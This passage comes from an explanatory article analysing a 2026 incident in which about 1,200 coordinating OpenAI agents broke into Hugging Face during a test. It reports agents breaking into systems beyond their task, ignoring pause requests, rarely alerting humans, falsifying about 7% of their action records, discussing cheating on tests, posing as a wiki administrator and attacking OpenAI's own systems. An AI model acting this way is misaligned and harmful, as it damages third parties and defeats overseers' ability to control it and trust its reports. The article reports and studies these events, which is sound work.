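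Cotra's "50%" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring how close an event is to a takeover. The second half could also be much harder than the first. The agents would have to withstand people who knew about them and controlled their electricity and computers, whereas in July they mostly faced people who hadn't noticed them. But she was comparing how large, cooperative and deceptive the groups were, and all three increased enormously in six months.

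One reason to be less alarmed is that the agents were only trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents that aim only for a good score have no obvious reason to seize power once the test is over. Many of them even agreed to end their own runs rather than fight to survive.

But the agents broke into a company for a test score, so people can't rely on modest goals to keep agents from causing harm. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, yet very few changed what they did. One refused to take part. An agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after one of them vetoed it as manipulative. The investigators searched about 1,300 records for agents that thought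 of alerting a person, and found between three and six, none of which did so.

Others put more of the blame on people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to serious gaps in monitoring and governance. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with the problems in early July didn't realise what this meant. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Wijk and colleagues think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not investigate this.

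Better oversight might well have prevented the attack, so Cotra's scenario is less likely if companies learn from it. This is consistent with the view that a system can be dangerous without superior intelligence, because the ability an attacker needs depends on the defence, and a poorly supervised system needs less. The agents still had to find their own way into Hugging Face, whose security was not OpenAI's responsibility.

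### One mind or many workers

Journalists, researchers and some of the agents themselves have called the 1,200 agents a "swarm". CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* defines a swarm as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, which may be harmless. The experts it quotes disagree about how united such a group is. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a halt to AI development, compares it to a colony of bees and says it may be better to think of it as "one single mind". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains people in cybersecurity, describes agents that divide the work, leave notes for one another and try another approach when one is blocked.

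If the agents formed a single mind, one could ask whether that mind was smarter than a human, as Bostrom does with collective superintelligence. If they were more like the staff of a company, it makes more sense to ask how well they cooperated and what they had access to. The defences might also differ. People can disrupt a company by removing its managers or cutting off its communications, but this might not work against a leaderless colony.

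Lee's description fits the evidence better. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and argued over who was in charge. One agent invented the personal inbox without knowing that another already had. OpenAI says the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". David Rein, a METR researcher who didn't work on the investigation, called it a "complex mini-society", according to Mother Jones.

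But Krueger's comparison captures how readily the agents joined in. Employees usually want to know what they will be paid and whether a project is legal, while many of these agents took on work almost as soon as they found the board. Some understood messages that would have baffled an outsider. Most were copies of the same model with similar tasks, so they had much in common before they communicated. "Swarm" is a reasonable name for such a group as long as it doesn't imply that the agents thought or acted as one.

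### What the investigators could not check

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not question the research model, and OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. It allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders influenced some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings.

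The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Mother Jones reports that one of them half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

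The records were not fully reliable. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified some of their recorded actions. All the cases investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to find. Many other records had short gaps.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board itself, and the investigators traced almost all of a random sample of 100 messages to agents whose records they had. Hugging Face also has its own evidence of the break-in. The agents' motives and the skill of their teamwork are less certain. An AI model classified the motives from the agents' written reasoning, and the same model may have exaggerated how well they worked together.

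CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that other researchers have since discovered a message board that OpenAI's agents had started in May on an obscure German wiki. It held about 18,000 messages, some of them about cheating on tests. The agents there also called themselves a "swarm" and posed as one of the wiki's administrators. This makes it harder to treat the July board as a one-off. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached outside networks during tests, in what seem to be smaller incidents.

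The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems happened mostly outside the period the investigators were allowed to examine. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it "probably the most alarming event in this whole episode", partly because no outsider had published an assessment of how the agents did it.
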